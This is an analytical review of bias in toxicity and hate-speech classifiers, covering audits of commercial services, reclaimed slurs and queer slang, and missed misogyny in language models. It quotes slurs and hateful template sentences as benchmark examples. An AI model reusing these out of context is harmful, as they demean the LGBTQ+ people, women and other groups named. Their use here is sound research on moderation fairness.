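A classifier can learn to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity even if every training label is correct. People used the word as an insult on Wikipedia, and annotators could correctly mark those comments as toxic. Harmless uses were scarce, so the researchers added harmless sentences containing the affected words to correct the imbalance.

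Researchers measured the bias by inserting 51 identity terms into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", to produce 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The original network mislabeled nontoxic sentences as toxic at the highest rates when they contained "queer", "bisexual", "transgender", "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual".

"Bisexual" appeared in about 38 training comments, of which perhaps one was toxic, so word counts do not explain why it is on that list. A plausible reason is that neural networks often use similar numbers to represent words that occur in similar contexts, so what the network learned about "gay" could have carried over to "bisexual". If so, developers cannot find every affected word by counting words in the training comments.

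Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased score from an unfair result. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, high scores for comments containing "gay" make it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments about gay people may appear sooner, which delays other people's comments.

### The same problem with words for women

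Misogyny detectors risk making this mistake with "woman" and related words. Their training data consists largely of posts about women, many of them abusive, so a detector can learn to treat a word that is neutral in ordinary conversation as evidence of misogyny. Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended bias in misogyny detection*, made the first attempt to measure and reduce this bias. They built a set of artificial sentences, similar to Jigsaw's templates, and found that a mitigation step reduced their detector's bias.

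The words that trigger false alarms therefore depend on the classifier's training data. A detector trained on attacks on women may wrongly flag harmless text containing "woman", while a general toxicity classifier may handle that word well but wrongly flag harmless text containing "gay". The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited fit the second description. Terms for women raised their scores only slightly, while terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised them more than terms for any other group.

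### An audit of five commercial services

Developers had known about identity-term bias for years when Hartmann and colleagues audited five services to see whether the companies had fixed it. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language service. OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested, so the results describe these services as they were in 2024.

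The audit used four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate. ToxiGen also contains implicit hate, but a language model wrote much of it. The researchers compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

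They first measured ordinary error rates. HateXplain and ToxiGen show the contrast between explicit and implicit hate most clearly:

| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
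| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

One of these figures looks wrong. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so OpenAI's two error rates on them imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the audit reports 70%. If the 70% figure is right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33%.

On the HateXplain dataset, all five services flagged at least 40% of harmless posts. On ToxiGen, they flagged far fewer harmless texts but missed many more hateful ones than on HateXplain. Google's service still flagged so many texts about some groups that its scores were of little use for those groups. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though only half were hateful.

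For individual groups, the main comparison uses pinned AUC, on which random scores would give 0.5.

| Service | Civil Comments: LGBTQIA+ | Civil Comments: female | ToxiGen: LGBTQIA+ | ToxiGen: female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Microsoft | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Perspective | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

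On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective did worse on LGBTQIA+ content than on content about any of the other seven groups. On ToxiGen, Microsoft did no better than guessing on LGBTQIA+ content. The pattern did not hold on HateXplain, where OpenAI's pinned AUC was 0.95 for LGBTQIA+ content and 0.86 for content about women, and Perspective did equally well on both. Pinned AUC does not show whether false positives or false negatives were more common.

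To isolate the effect of identity terms, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they swapped neutral terms for minorities and the corresponding majorities in existing sentences. The 34 pairs of terms produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Jigsaw's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the average score on every service and in both sets of sentences. Terms for Latinx people usually lowered it slightly. The swaps changed OpenAI's scores least overall. Amazon's scores changed strongly with terms for Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences.

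On most services, the swaps changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the scale, since a score cannot exceed 1. If the rest of a sentence already produces a score of 0.95, an identity term can add at most 0.05. The same term can raise the score of a friendly or factual sentence much more, which can cause a false alarm.

In the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP to find which words contributed to the errors. SHAP hides different combinations of words and estimates each word's contribution from the changes in score. Applying it only to misclassified texts from two datasets still took more than a million queries. "Gay" was among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, and to those of Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential words were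 identity terms.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by apparent cause. One category was for neutral statements in which only the name of the group had raised the score:

| Service | Share of its false positives in this category |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% |
| Amazon | 20% |
| Google | 18% |
| OpenAI | 15% |
| Perspective | 6% |

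Perspective's low share suggests that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce the bias had some effect, although a low share of errors doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate. Many other false positives were descriptive statements about a group, and some were replies to hate speech or uses of reclaimed slurs. The two readers agreed only moderately when they sorted texts independently, so the percentages are approximate. They also judged some of the "false positives" to be hateful, including 13% of Perspective's, so some apparent false alarms are errors in the dataset's labels.

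### Why the same habit lets hate through

Relying on identity terms can also cause false negatives. A classifier that has learned to look for a group's name may miss attacks that avoid it. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no race.

Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the sampled false negatives were implicit hate, and 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar term. In another 4% to 9%, positive words seem to have caused the error. "Lucky", "health" and "brave" were among the words that lowered the scores of hateful ToxiGen texts. The services can therefore miss an insult phrased as a compliment, even though they flag a plain statement that someone is gay.

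Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services' reliance on identity terms explains both the false alarms and the missed implicit hate. The explanation for the false alarms has strong support, because swapping only the identity term changed the scores. The explanation for the missed hate is less certain, because implicit hate usually lacks swearing and threats as well as group names, and any of these absences could explain a low score. Researchers could test this directly by adding a group's name to the missed texts and checking whether the services then flag them.

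The threshold also contributed to Perspective's errors on ToxiGen. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones, and identity-term bias makes harmless texts about gay people especially likely to be flagged.

### The HateBench rerun and its impossible number

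Newer evidence comes from text that language models wrote. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to say something good, neutral or harmful about each of 34 groups. Human annotators labeled the 7,838 usable answers, and the researchers ran eight detectors on them. Perspective's F1 score ranged from 0.93 for texts about Christians to 0.67 for texts about gay people.

Shen and colleagues also replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the score changed. "Gay" had the most influence on scores from Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open detector. This would show bias only if "gay" had the same influence in harmless sentences, but they did not report those separately. In a hateful sentence, removing the targeted group's name should lower the score.

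Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with newer language models and updated detectors, including OpenAI's current omni-moderation model. They report that Perspective failed drastically in the category for gay people, correctly flagging 87 texts as hate speech and wrongly flagging 508. One of the texts it flagged begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." Every other detector except BERT-HateXplain also did badly in this category.

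The numbers imply that only 15% of Perspective's flags in this category were correct, but the 508 false positives do not fit either of the study's collections of machine-written text. The new collection has 314 texts about gay people, of which 44% are labeled hateful, leaving about 175 harmless ones. The original HateBench collection has 222, about 138 of them harmless. Flagging every harmless text in both collections would have produced only about 313 false positives.

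Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds caused the problem, because it disappears when they use the original study's results. They had chosen a new threshold for each detector to maximize its F1 score. A low threshold can turn harmless texts into false positives, but it cannot produce more false positives than there are harmless texts. Their comparison also shows that Perspective's new threshold was close to the original study's.

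Wrong labels could explain a small part of the problem. The team could not label 16,524 generated texts by hand, so it had GPT-5-mini label most of them. To test this method, the team also had GPT-5-mini label the original HateBench texts, and its labels differed from the human ones in 13.6% of cases. In most of these cases, 748 in all, GPT-5-mini labeled a harmless text as hateful. These mistakes hide false alarms, because a detector that flags such a text appears to be right.

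GPT-5-mini's mistakes inflate the count of false positives only when it labels a hateful text harmless. It did this with 270 texts that people had judged hateful, about 7% of all the texts it labeled harmless. At that rate, about 13 of the 175 texts about gay people that were labeled harmless would really be hateful. The rate for this category may be higher, but even if every label in it were wrong, the collection would still have only 314 texts.

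The count may come from a third collection that both teams used, a corpus of social media comments. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, it has 39,565 comments, enough to contain 508 harmless ones about gay people. Becker and colleagues do not say that they took the figure from there. If they did, labels would matter much more, because comments in this corpus are scored on a continuous scale of hatefulness and someone has to decide where hate speech begins. With a high cutoff, many hostile comments would count as harmless, and a detector that flagged them would seem to be wrong.

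The figure of 508 therefore does not measure how often Perspective wrongly flags texts about gay people. The flagged example is still a clear false alarm, and it shows that the error persisted in 2026.

### Is it the word or the sentence?

The main objection to findings of identity-term bias is that most comparisons use different sentences for each group, so a gap may reflect the sentences rather than the group's name. In HateBench, Perspective did much worse on machine-written texts about gay people than on those about straight people, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.83 respectively. On comments written by people, it did better on those about gay people, scoring 0.80 against 0.76. An auditor using only one of these datasets could therefore reach a different conclusion about which group Perspective treats worse than an auditor using the other.

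Tests that hold the sentence constant answer this objection well, and their results are consistent for words such as "gay". Dixon and colleagues put every term into the same templates and found the most false positives for LGBTQ+ terms. Garg and colleagues changed only one word and moved the score across almost the whole scale. Hartmann and colleagues found higher scores for LGBTQIA+ terms on all five services, both in artificial templates and in real posts. The sentences cannot explain these differences, because they were the same for both groups.

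The name of the group may not explain every gap. Google's service had wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected it to react strongly to terms for them. When they swapped only the terms, they found no large effect. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms instead, and they call for more research. If they are right, correcting only for the word "Muslim" would leave most of those errors in place.

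## When a community's own language is read as hate

Hardly anyone would defend a classifier that flags a sentence only because it contains "gay", a neutral word. Slurs are harder to classify. They usually express contempt, and a classifier that ignored them would miss a great deal of abuse. But lesbian, gay and transgender people also use slurs for themselves and their friends, trade insults as a form of affection, and give ordinary words meanings that outsiders do not know. A classifier trained mostly on other people's speech can misclassify all of this as hate.

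### How a slur is reclaimed

Dorn and colleagues explain that a slur assigns a person to a group and conveys an attitude toward that group, often disgust or hatred. When members of the group reclaim the word, it still names them but no longer conveys contempt. Philosophers of language have proposed several accounts of how this works.

In *Pride and Prejudiced*, Robin Jeshion (2020) distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use the word publicly and defiantly to present their identity as something to be proud of. The standard example is "queer", which outsiders now use too, as in "queer studies". In insular reclamation, people use the word among themselves to express solidarity, and outsiders do not gain permission to use it. The n-word is the best-known case.

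In *Slurs and Appropriation*, Claudia Bianchi (2014) compares reclaiming a slur to irony. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm echoes a thought to mock it. Similarly, a lesbian who calls her friend by a slur echoes how bigots use the word while making clear that she rejects their attitude. Listeners have to recognize the rejection, and they usually can because they know that she is a lesbian herself.

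These accounts imply different tasks for a classifier. Developers can train it on the new meaning of "queer" by adding recent examples to its data. More examples help less with a word that only insiders may use. Such a word keeps its contemptuous meaning alongside the friendly one, so the classifier has to identify who is speaking. If Bianchi is right, it also has to detect an attitude that the speaker may never state.

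Some slurs have been reclaimed more fully than others. Dorn and colleagues cite research that ranks "queer" among the LGBTQ+ slurs people are least likely to find offensive, whereas "dyke" remains taboo even though lesbians hold annual Dyke Marches partly to reclaim it. Acceptance of a word varies with people's age, gender and sexual orientation, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes mixed attitudes toward reclaimed language within the same community.

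### Playful insults and the drag queen study

Some queer speech sounds hostile without containing any slur. Drag queens, for example, practice "reading", pointing out each other's flaws with wit and exaggeration. Linguists call this mock rudeness or mock impoliteness. It builds solidarity and prepares people for the real insults they expect to hear elsewhere.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, tested how Perspective handles such language by comparing its scores for tweets by white nationalists and by prominent American drag queens who had competed on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race*. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective had failed to account for the different meanings that conventionally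 offensive words can have in LGBTQ speech.

The ranking became one of the best-known results in this field, but it does not by itself show that Perspective made more mistakes about drag queens. Perspective measures toxicity, and white nationalists can argue for racial separation in polite language, so a low score for such a tweet may be consistent with the tool's purpose. A drag queen who swears in every second tweet will get a high average score even if she never attacks anyone. Part of the result therefore reflects the difference between toxicity and hate speech.

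The researchers did not have a correct label for each tweet, so they could not count errors. Their reading of individual tweets is better evidence of misclassification than the ranking, but it doesn't provide an error rate. Famous performers whose work includes insulting each other are also a poor sample of LGBTQ people in general.

Swearing probably explains much of the problem. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments that Perspective gave high toxicity scores but human raters did not find toxic. In the sample, 82% of these false alarms involved profanity, as in "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Another 4% used negative words affectionately, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing". Perspective made these mistakes with the general public, but any community that swears in a friendly way will face them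 more often.

### One sentence, two possible authors

Dorn and colleagues built a dataset, QueerReclaimLex, to study reclaimed slurs under more controlled conditions. They replaced the slur with a blank in tweets they had collected to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important". They then filled each blank with eight words in turn, from "queer" to several that most people still find deeply offensive, which gave 872 texts.

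Two annotators labeled each text, from a group of six recruited through Queer in AI, a network for queer researchers. They judged each text once as if an in-group author had written it and once as if an out-group author had, and noted whether the text itself implied an in-group author.

Annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by an in-group author and 82.4% harmful if written by an out-group author.

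Part of this gap comes from the instructions. The annotators worked from a list of eleven kinds of harm. Nine of these, including using a slur pejoratively and negatively stereotyping a minority, applied only to out-group authors. An in-group author's text counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system such as sexism. An annotator who thought a gay man had insulted other gay men therefore had little basis in the instructions for marking his text as harmful. The figures reflect both the annotators' own views and a rule the researchers set.

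Two of the annotators also sorted the texts by how the author used the slur, which mattered a great deal, as did who the author was. In-group texts were more often harmful when the author applied the word to someone else or to a group, and never harmful when the author was recalling a time someone had used it. Out-group texts were less often harmful when the author quoted the slur, discussed it or objected to someone else using it.

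Annotators could also mark a text as uncertain. Dorn and colleagues do not explain how they scored those answers, but they appear to have dropped them, judging by the sample sizes. Their results cover 752 of the 872 texts for in-group authors and 641 for out-group authors, which leaves out 120 and 231. They mention 82 uncertain labels for in-group authors and 221 for out-group authors, and they removed 88 texts that one annotator had marked harmful and the other harmless. These counts add up to roughly, but not exactly, the number of texts left out.

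If the percentages describe only the remaining texts, the true share of harmful texts could be from 13% to 27% for in-group authors and from 61% to 87% for out-group authors, depending on how one counts the missing texts. These ranges are far apart, so the main finding holds. But the missing texts are probably the hardest to judge, so excluding them makes the task look easier than it is.

### The limit for a classifier that cannot identify the author

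A classifier that has no information about the author must give a text the same label whether an in-group member or an outsider wrote it. If it flags every text, it is wrong about 84.5% of them when the authors are in-group members, and if it flags none, it is wrong about 82.4% of them when the authors are outsiders.

A more discerning classifier can do better, but only up to a point. Whenever the correct answer depends on the author, a single verdict must be wrong for one of the two. This is the case for at least 82.4% − 15.5% = 66.9% of the texts, so

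error rate for in-group authors + error rate for out-group authors ≥ 66.9%

The figure is approximate because the two percentages come from slightly different sets of texts. A classifier that divided the errors evenly would misclassify about a third of the texts for each kind of author, even if it interpreted every sentence correctly, and more training data cannot remove these errors.

If in-group members write more than about 48% of texts like these, a platform makes fewer mistakes by leaving them all up than by removing them all. A lesbian forum and a general news site could therefore reasonably choose opposite defaults for the same word.

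Many real posts contain clues that the author belongs to the group being discussed. For 464 of the texts, both annotators agreed that the author was clearly an in-group member. One of the templates contains a joke about a group, followed by "some of us are actually really dumb". An outsider is unlikely to write "us" there, so a classifier that used the pronoun could classify such a text correctly without any other information about the author.

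### What the F1 scores hide

Dorn and colleagues tested whether existing tools notice these clues. They ran Perspective, Detoxify and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mistral, an open model from the French company of the same name. The language models received one of three prompts:

- The plain prompt contained the annotators' definition of harm, an explanation of in-group and out-group, and the post.
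- The identity prompt added a sentence saying whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post.
- The prompt with worked examples also included four posts with their authors' group, a harm score and a short explanation of the score.

The paper's main result is that no language model achieved an F1 score above 0.24 on texts with clear signs of an in-group author, whichever prompt it received. In *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the University of Southern California, where the researchers work, Cohen takes this to mean that models were right less than 24% of the time in some cases. This misreads the score, because F1 does not count harmless posts that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

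Those ignored posts made up almost the whole sample. Every recall figure for these 464 texts is a multiple of one fifteenth, such as 0.47, 0.60 or 0.93, which suggests that only 15 of the texts were harmful. With so few harmful texts, even a very good classifier gets a poor F1 score. One that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would score 0.57.

Mistral got the highest score, 0.24, with the prompt that included worked examples. It caught 5 of the 15 harmful texts and wrongly flagged about 21 of the 449 harmless ones. It therefore classified about 93% of the texts correctly, while flagging nothing would have been correct for about 97%.

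The scores for the full set of texts also need a baseline. For in-group authors, a program that flagged everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.155, and therefore

F1 = 2 × 0.155 × 1 / (0.155 + 1) = 0.27

For in-group authors, GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt scored about 0.30, hardly better than flagging every text would. For out-group authors, flagging every text would score 0.90, and none of the five models scored above 0.82. Much of the large gap between the models' scores for in-group and out-group authors therefore comes from how common harmful texts were in each set.

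False positive rates are more informative because they do not depend on how many texts are harmful. The researchers did not publish these rates, but precision, recall and the share of harmful texts are enough to estimate them. The rates in this table are rounded to the nearest five percentage points, and all figures assume an in-group author.

| Model and prompt | All texts: harmless flagged | All texts: harmful caught | Clear in-group author: harmless flagged | Clear in-group author: harmful caught |
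|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 65% | 66% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 80% | 97% | 60% | 93% |
| LLaMA 2, plain | 70% | 90% | 45% | 87% |
| Mistral, plain | 40% | 65% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples | 35% | 90% | 15–20% | 73% |
| LLaMA 2, worked examples | 20% | 78% | 15% | 73% |
| Mistral, worked examples | 10% | 28% | 5% | 33% |

GPT-3.5 has a range in one cell because two of its published figures disagree.

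The table supports the paper's main criticism. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged about four out of five harmless texts by in-group authors, and LLaMA 2 flagged more than two thirds. Detoxify flagged harmless and harmful texts at about the same rate, so its verdicts did not indicate whether a text was harmful. However, the researchers had chosen the original tweets because Detoxify rated them highly toxic, so its false positive rate on ordinary tweets by non-binary people is surely lower.

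On texts with clear signs of an in-group author, the models had their lowest F1 scores but wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless texts than in the full set. The table therefore does not support the claim that they performed worst on these texts. Either the models made some use of clues such as "us", or these texts were friendlier. Even so, a 60% false positive rate on such texts is very high.

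### Telling a model who wrote the post

The identity prompt gives the model information about the author that text-only classifiers lack, but the benefit was limited. When the prompt identified the author as an in-group member, LLaMA 2's false positive rate rose from about 70% to 75%. The rates for GPT-3.5 and Mistral fell, but none of the three models had an F1 score above 0.39.

The same prompt had a stronger effect on posts by outsiders. GPT-3.5 caught 80% of the harmful ones, up from 64%, and LLaMA 2 caught 80%, up from 54%, but Mistral's rate fell from 32% to 20%. LLaMA 2 therefore became stricter with outsiders but not more lenient with insiders, although the prompt explained both.

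Telling the models that the author belonged to the in-group raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39 and barely changed the scores of the other two models. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, where Dorn and colleagues write that this information lowered F1 by 19.8% on average.

Worked examples helped much more. They cut LLaMA 2's false positive rate from about 70% to 20% while it still caught 78% of the harmful texts. Mistral's rate fell from about 40% to 10%, but it also missed most of the harmful texts, and its F1 score dropped from 0.36 to 0.30. For an in-group author whose harmless posts kept disappearing, the examples would still have made Mistral much better, which the F1 score alone doesn't show.

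The researchers also checked how much the models' harm scores depended on which slur a text contained. All three language models gave their highest average scores to texts with "fag", "shemale" and "tranny". With the plain prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The share for the models fell as the prompts supplied more context. The annotators judged mainly by the sentence and its supposed author, while the models also gave considerable weight to which slur was used.

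The study is small, and the filled-in templates are not independent, since each sentence is used in eight texts. Swapping the words also produces some combinations that nobody would naturally write. The four annotators who described themselves were all between 25 and 34, and only two identified as transgender, so they were often judging slurs for groups they did not belong to.

All three language models are now several generations old, so their 2024 error rates may not describe current systems. Researchers have since tested newer models on reclaimed slurs in a November 2026 audit and in a contest called MultiPRIDE.

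### Slang in its mainstream sense

Slurs are only a small part of queer vocabulary. *SLAyiNG* covers more than 500 queer slang terms, and the glossaries that list them label about 15% as slurs or potentially offensive. Its researchers searched Reddit posts, podcast transcripts and film subtitles for sentences that use the terms in their queer sense. They kept 3,405 sentences that annotators considered harmless, and volunteers checked the labels on a sample.

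A toxicity filter built for Dolma, a large collection of training text for language models, flagged 7.8% of these sentences. A version of the HateBERT classifier trained on ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly implicit hate, flagged 31.2%, and all the flags from both classifiers were false positives.

The Dolma filter gave its highest toxicity scores to gay men's slang, while HateBERT gave its highest to bisexual women's. Among individual terms, both classifiers scored reclaimed slurs highest, but some other expressions scored just as high, including "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly, and "drag family", which is not an insult. Much drag slang comes from Black and Latin American communities in the United States, so these errors can affect people who belong to more than one minority.

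The clearest example is "cunty", which in queer slang means excellent, especially in a feminine way. The researchers suspect that the classifiers treat it as a misogynistic slur, its mainstream sense. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have replaced the word with "fabulous" in the same sentences and measured how far the scores fell.

The overall rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers report no results for similar Reddit and podcast sentences without slang. If HateBERT also flagged 31% of those, its problem would be with informal speech in general rather than queer slang in particular.

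A smaller test in the same study shows what the classifiers gain from their false alarms. It contains 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences with queer slang. The published precision and recall give these error rates:

| Classifier | Harmless sentences flagged | Harmful sentences missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma filter | 6% | 71% | 0.43 |
| Detoxify | 13% | 45% | 0.65 |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 12% | 45% | 0.66 |
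| ToxiGen HateBERT | 31% | 20% | 0.76 |

The researchers call HateBERT the best of the four because it has the highest F1 score, but it wrongly flags more than twice as much harmless speech as any of the others. The Dolma filter makes the fewest of these errors, mainly because it misses most of the abuse.

They also compare Detoxify's F1 score of 0.65 on their own sentences with its scores of 0.25 and 0.59 on QueerReclaimLex, and conclude that reclaimed slurs cause more errors than other slang. The F1 scores cannot establish this, because F1 depends on the share of harmful sentences, which is half in their dataset but 15.5% and 82.4% in the two QueerReclaimLex comparisons. False positive rates are a better basis for comparison, and they also support the conclusion, at 13% on their sentences and about 65% on QueerReclaimLex. But some of that difference must come from the way Dorn and colleagues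 used Detoxify to select their tweets.

Classifiers can also mistake a harmless everyday word for a slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* examined texts on which Perspective's score for identity attacks differed most from human judgments. In one of them, Perspective had treated British slang for a cigarette as an attack on gay men. Perspective also gave high scores to texts that repeated a slur or combined several, even when the author was quoting someone else's abuse or reclaiming the words.

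### Knowing what a word means

One might expect these errors to disappear as language models learn more slang. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked four models to define queer terms found in 1,024 sentences from Urban Dictionary. They checked a sample of the answers from two of the models by hand, with 50 definitions for each model and prompt:

| Model | Correct with the term alone | Correct with an example sentence and a hint that the term is queer slang |
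|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 90% |

The remaining 10% of Llama's answers in the last column were partly correct. Without context, the models often gave the everyday meaning of words such as "bear", which in gay slang is a large, hairy man. They could infer the meaning of even a rare coinage like "lesbotorium" when given context.

A moderation system normally sees the whole post, which gives it context like the example sentence, but no hint. If it runs on a recent language model, it should therefore understand most queer slang. That was much less certain for the small classifiers in the *SLAyiNG* tests. But Denitto and Savoldi did not ask the models to flag anything, and they had removed hostile and vulgar sentences from the data. Their results show that the models can explain a friendly use of a word, but not that they can distinguish it from a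 hostile one.

Understanding a community's language and treating the community fairly may also be separate abilities. *SLAyiNG* compared versions of a small language model trained on 25 different collections of text. Versions that showed less prejudice on a test of stereotypes about queer people tended to be worse at predicting sentences with queer slang. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance, so it does not establish a trade-off. A similar model improved on both measures after further training on the paper's harmless slang sentences.

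A recent model can also define a term correctly but leave out information a moderator needs. Denitto and Savoldi found that some otherwise correct answers did not mention that a term was reclaimed, or that it could be harmful when outsiders used it.

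## When abuse of women and transgender people is missed

When a classifier misses abuse, the post stays up and its target can read it. Some current language models miss plainly worded hatred of women, including sentences that they flag when the target is another group. Classifiers often miss hostility toward transgender people because it contains no slurs or insults.

### What HateCheck tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the test suite that Wang and Song took their templates from, because a single accuracy figure does not show which kinds of speech a classifier gets wrong. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organizations that work on online hate. They used the findings to design 29 tests, each a set of short sentences that isolates one kind of expression. Eighteen tests contain hate in different forms, such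 as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants".

The researchers kept only sentences that at least four of five annotators labeled as intended, and they left out humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The suite has 3,728 sentences, most of which come from templates that name seven groups equally often.

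They ran it on two classifiers based on BERT, on Perspective, and on SiftNinja, a commercial filter. Four of the tests show how differently these tools fail:

| Test | Example | BERT classifiers: correct | Perspective: correct | SiftNinja: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | 89% and 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Implied contempt | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | 71% and 61% | 85% | 0% |
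| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | 21% and 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27% and 33% | 16% | 80% |

One BERT classifier caught 89% of open hatred toward a group but also flagged 79% of neutral mentions of it. Much of the classifier's success therefore came from reacting to the group's name. SiftNinja flagged no neutral mentions but missed nearly all the hatred.

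Röttger and colleagues reported that the two BERT classifiers also made more mistakes on some groups, such as women, than on others. Wang and Song put the error rate for abuse of women at about twice the rate for other groups. Röttger and colleagues did not report this bias for the commercial tools.

### The same sentence about seven groups

In September 2026, Wang and Song used the suite to test four language models from Chinese companies, all suited to labeling large numbers of texts. Their main comparison uses the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups. It measures each group's excess error, which is how much more often a model was wrong about that group than about the other six.

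| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates on which the verdict depended on the group | Extra misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4 and DeepSeek clearly missed more hate against women. GLM's gap was small, and MiniMax's could be due to chance. Balanced accuracy does not reveal these gaps. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap.

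Women are one of seven groups and the target of a seventh of the hateful sentences. If the miss rate for those sentences is 8.3 points higher, the overall miss rate rises by about 1.2 points and balanced accuracy falls by only about 0.6 points.

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. Nine had altered spelling and eight were open expressions of dislike. The others included "Women are just so sickening." When Hy4 misclassified a statement, it tended to misclassify misspelled variants too, which suggests a consistent blind spot. Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would not close the gap between women and other groups, because the models were about as confident in their errors about each.

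No model missed hate against trans people significantly more often than hate against the other groups. The only other group with a clear gap was immigrants, whom Hy4 underprotected by 2.9 points.

### Hatred recast as personal dislike

The models also had to give a reason for each verdict, so Wang and Song could compare the reasons for different versions of the same sentence. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labeled the version about trans people as hateful because of "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

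The researchers searched the models' reasons for phrases that mention a protected group and for phrases that deny a group was the target or describe the hostility as personal. Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups on 30 templates. On 22 of these, the reason it gave for the miss denied that a group was the target or described the hostility as personal, while at least one reason it gave for another group mentioned that group's protected status. DeepSeek showed the same contrast on 9 of 16 such templates and GLM on 4 of 6.

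These counts are probably somewhat too high. The list of personalizing phrases includes "toward a woman" but no equivalent such as "toward a Muslim", so the search could find more personalization in reasons about women even if a model treated both groups alike. The printed examples, however, show a difference that does not depend on the search.

A more serious objection is that some of the swaps may change the meaning, as with the asymmetric pairs that Garg and colleagues described. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to an individual woman, whereas "that immigrant" draws attention to the person's group. GLM, for instance, flagged "I really am just going to murder that trans person" but classified the version about a woman as exaggerated frustration with an individual. A human moderator might agree that the second sentence is a threat but not hate speech.

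This objection does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which cannot be about an individual. It also does not explain how the models treated personal abuse elsewhere in the suite. All four labeled "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed" as hate speech, although HateCheck counts them as harmless because they attack no protected group. GLM therefore labeled a call to kill an unnamed woman as hateful, but a stated intention to murder one as not hateful. If these models normally count personal abuse as hate speech, they should not exempt an attack on a woman because it is "personal".

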